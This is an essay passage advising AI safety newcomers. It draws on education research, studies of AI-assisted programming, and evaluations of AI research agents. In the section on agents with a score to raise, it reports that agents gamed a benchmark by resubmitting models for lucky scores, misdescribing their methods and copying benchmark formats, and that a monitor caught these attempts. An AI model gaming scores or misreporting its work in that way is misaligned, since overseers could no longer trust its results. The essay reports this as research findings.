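The closest experiments studied people learning things other than AI safety research. Education researchers have tested whether students learn more when they attempt a problem before the lesson on it, and computer scientists have tested how much programmers learn when an AI system helps them. Evaluations of AI agents are also relevant, because a newcomer gains less from learning a skill if an agent can soon do the work for her.

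### Attempting a problem before the lesson

Most teachers explain a method and then set problems on it. In *productive failure*, an approach that the learning scientist Manu Kapur has studied for many years, students try to solve a problem before the teacher explains the method. They usually fail, but they find out where their own ideas are wrong, which may help them see why the correct method works. The explanation afterwards is essential, because students who only struggle may never discover the right answer.

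Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021), with 166 comparisons between students who tried a problem before the lesson and students who had the lesson first. Those who tried the problem first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in that group did better than about 64% of the students who had the lesson first. A related set of meta-analyses, *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction*, found a larger advantage when teachers closely followed Kapur's design.

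Sinha told the education magazine Tech & Learning that reversing the order is worth about twice as much as a year with an outstanding teacher. That comparison probably overstates the benefit, since tests on one recent lesson tend to show larger effects than exams at the end of a year. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) found a difference of only 0.08 standard deviations between students who had help during their first attempt and students who didn't, which could easily be chance.

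Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller expected the opposite result for complicated material. They work with cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner searching for a solution uses most of this capacity on the search and has little left for learning. The problem is worst when the material has high *element interactivity*, meaning a learner must consider many parts together to understand any of them.

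*Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction* tested whether pupils of about ten learned more about light energy efficiency when the lesson came before or after problem-solving. In an experiment with 64 pupils, those who had the lesson first did better on problems like the ones in the lesson. The two groups did equally well on transfer problems, which require pupils to apply the idea in a new setting. In a later experiment with another 71 pupils and more complex material, the lesson-first group did better on both kinds of problem.

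Ashman and colleagues ran two small experiments on one school topic, against 166 comparisons on the other side. But they assigned pupils at random and changed only the order, which they say few studies in this area do. If the problem-first group also gets a lesson that discusses its failed attempts, some of the 0.36 advantage may come from the better lesson rather than from the order.

*Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first* (Chen and Kalyuga, 2020) suggests that whether students should start with a lesson or a problem depends on several factors, including element interactivity. Trying the problem first should help most when students know enough to make a sensible attempt and a teacher then explains the answer. Starting with the lesson should help most when the material has many parts that are new to the student.

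### Problems without a known answer

These studies kept the subject the same and changed whether the problem or the explanation came first, so they don't test the choice between skills-first and views-first advice, which differ in the subject they put first. Advisers on both sides already tell newcomers to try things before they study much, whether by writing code or by inventing proposals for a safe AGI.

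The school and university tasks also had known answers. A pupil who gets a calculation wrong can compare it with the correct method within the hour. Replicating a published paper is fairly similar, because a newcomer can check her numbers against the published ones, but she has nothing like that to check a threat model against.

Threat models also have many interacting parts. To judge whether a company could lose control of an AI system, a newcomer has to think about how training shapes the system's goals, how well the company could detect bad goals, and what its managers would do if they found them. According to cognitive load theory, she should start with worked examples, such as a step-by-step explanation of an existing threat model. An introductory course includes several. She could still spend 20 minutes on each week's question before doing the reading. These attempts would take under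 three hours in total over an eight-week course, so she would lose little if the benefits of productive failure turned out not to apply.

### Who teaches research skills

People take years to become good researchers, compared with the hour or so a lesson lasts, and they learn many of their skills from others in their group. Feldon, Roksa and colleagues followed 336 doctoral students in the biological sciences at 53 American institutions for a study published in 2019. They found that the lab and mentoring activities of the faculty who ran the labs did not significantly predict how students' research skills developed.

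Other people in the lab did make a difference. According to Wayne State University, students were 4.5 times as likely to improve in a given year if advanced graduate students took part in lab discussions. They were five times as likely to improve if the discussions included postdocs (researchers with a doctorate but not yet a permanent post). The study calls this "cascading mentorship", where each person learns mainly from people a few years ahead.

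Feldon and colleagues observed laboratories without assigning students to them at random. Postdocs may talk more in laboratories that were already good, or that attract students who would have improved anyway. Faculty members may also matter in ways the study would miss, since they hire the postdocs and decide whether the group meets to discuss its work. Biology students also learn many techniques at the bench, where a busy professor may rarely be present.

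The study gives newcomers to AI safety a reason to look beyond a mentor's reputation. In the earlier calculations, people with good weekly guidance did best, and that guidance might come from a second-year fellow rather than a famous researcher. A newcomer could ask a prospective group who comments on junior members' experiments and how often. If people with two or three years' experience can teach much of what beginners need, the field may also have more potential mentors than Ngo's term "mentorship-constrained" suggests.

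The study doesn't show which order is better, because Feldon and colleagues measured research skills, not opinions about where a field should go. A researcher a few years ahead of a newcomer can spot a badly designed experiment, but she may have got her threat model from the same people the newcomer did.

### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

Many newcomers now have an AI coding assistant as well as a mentor, or instead of one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using an AI assistant affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help.

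Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. The assistant could write correct code for both tasks if a participant asked. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without using AI.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations, which means the average person without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, though everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out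 of time.

The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 participants into six groups:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
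| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, and the 12 in the top three about 33%. These groups are small, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able. Still, asking questions took little extra time. The people who let the assistant write everything finished less than five minutes before the two who went on to ask how the code worked.

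Shen did this work in an Anthropic fellowship and Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, so the company had no obvious interest in the result. They also found it hard to get people to work without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use it did.

An experiment by another team had similar results. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a five-by-five variant of noughts and crosses. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets. Both groups then answered questions, mostly from memory, about the code they had just submitted, and extended it with only the chatbot to help.

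The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but understood their code much less well. They did slightly better on the extension, but only because they started with better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the chatbot users did better.

With the agent, students who knew little web programming submitted code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but the students who knew more understood the code better. A mentor who sees only a finished project may therefore learn little about the newcomer who submitted it. The agent users knew they understood less, but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

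*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports the same pattern across controlled experiments: AI help can improve immediate results while leaving people's unaided ability unchanged or worse, depending a lot on how they use it. Nobody has measured whether AI is eroding skills across whole professions, and the paper does not claim that it is. Both programming experiments lasted only an hour or two and used models much weaker than current ones. People who delegate at first might catch up over several months. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because users don't have to work out what to ask.

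These results don't show that a newcomer should learn engineering before she thinks about risk, but they do suggest how much she will learn from the months she spends on engineering. If an agent writes her first transformer and she never asks how it works, she will finish Nanda's month of basics with working code and few of the skills. The skill she is most likely to miss is debugging, which researchers need because a faulty experiment often runs without an error message and produces a plausible number.

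### Agents with an open question

If AI agents could do entire research projects, it wouldn't matter much whether a new researcher built skills or views first. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a "shadow evaluation" to test whether they can. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, so it couldn't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper then reviewed the agent's work as if for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues distrust ordinary peer review for this purpose. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were rerun.

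They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first paper's question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The second's was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model is no longer the kind the model was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for its own computation and further credit for experiments.

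The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers, although the researchers had to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents. Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. But the persona agent, which had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches on small tests and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of this kind could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

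AI reviewers read the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new approach. The reviews mixed serious and minor criticisms in long lists, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

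Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, they saw most of the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models.

The test suggests that engineering skill alone will soon be less valuable to a new researcher, but not that they should study threat models instead. The agents failed because they couldn't tell when an experiment was too small to be conclusive, or which criticisms should make them start again. These judgments require research taste, which people develop mainly through supervised practice.

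### Agents with a score to raise

Agents did much better when they had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed and tried training methods, and saw how the trained model scored on three to five benchmarks.

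The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one a method closes. A method that raises a model from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale up to 1 closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails completely on any benchmark, so agents couldn't do well by solving only the easy part. For example, a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

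The best methods worked on all ten problems. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, that model closed 65% of the gap on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

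Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to propose methods for seven of the problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours. On all seven problems, the agents found a better method than the best human proposal, taking 6.4 hours on average.

This comparison favours the agents because the researchers had one attempt and couldn't see how it scored, whereas the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the 20% is the average for six researchers. It also says the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. Neither Anthropic nor the paper treats this as a direct contest. Both suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

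Chen and colleagues then compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Human judgement about research directions still mattered, though, because people had already made the most important decisions when they chose the ten problems and the benchmarks. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods didn't work more generally, so a careless choice of benchmarks would have produced methods that looked good but didn't help.

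People also had to watch for cheating. A monitor caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it gave a misleading description of its method or used training data that copied a benchmark's format. A supervisor needs to know how benchmarks and training work to understand why these are cheating, even if she never writes the code.

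### Why the two results differ

Both tests mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in their results comes largely from the task. On a benchmark, an agent can find out within an hour or so whether an idea worked, then try again. The two open questions gave no such feedback. Chen and colleagues recognise this limit and changed their paper's title to reflect it. The first version was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later one replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized". An earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also found that agents did better than human researchers, again on a measurable problem, which was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

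Much alignment research has no built-in score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of its most important tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers might then wrongly believe they had aligned a system. Someone has to be able to catch such errors, which takes both technical skill and a clear idea of what could go wrong.

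Deciding which failures deserve a benchmark requires something like a threat model, so a newcomer who wants to lead research has more reason than before to start thinking about risk early. One who wants to contribute has some reason too, because improving a known method on a known benchmark may no longer be a way into the field. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour, and they paid their human researchers $150.

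But she probably won't learn to judge experiments by reading about AI risk. Suppose a practice project takes her 60 hours of coding and 40 hours of deciding what to test and what the results mean. If an agent cuts the coding to 10 hours, she can do two projects in the same 100 hours and practise those decisions twice as often. If she spends another 15 hours per project checking that she understands the agent's code, she can still finish about one and a half projects. Given what happened to the students who built the game, the extra 15 hours are probably worth it.

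This advice could be out of date within a year. Before running their tests, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, to predict what agents could do as of June 2026. Nine of 11 predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. The agents fixed all but one. If experts can be that wrong about current agents, a newcomer shouldn't skip learning judgement or engineering because of a forecast of what agents will be able to do when she finishes training.
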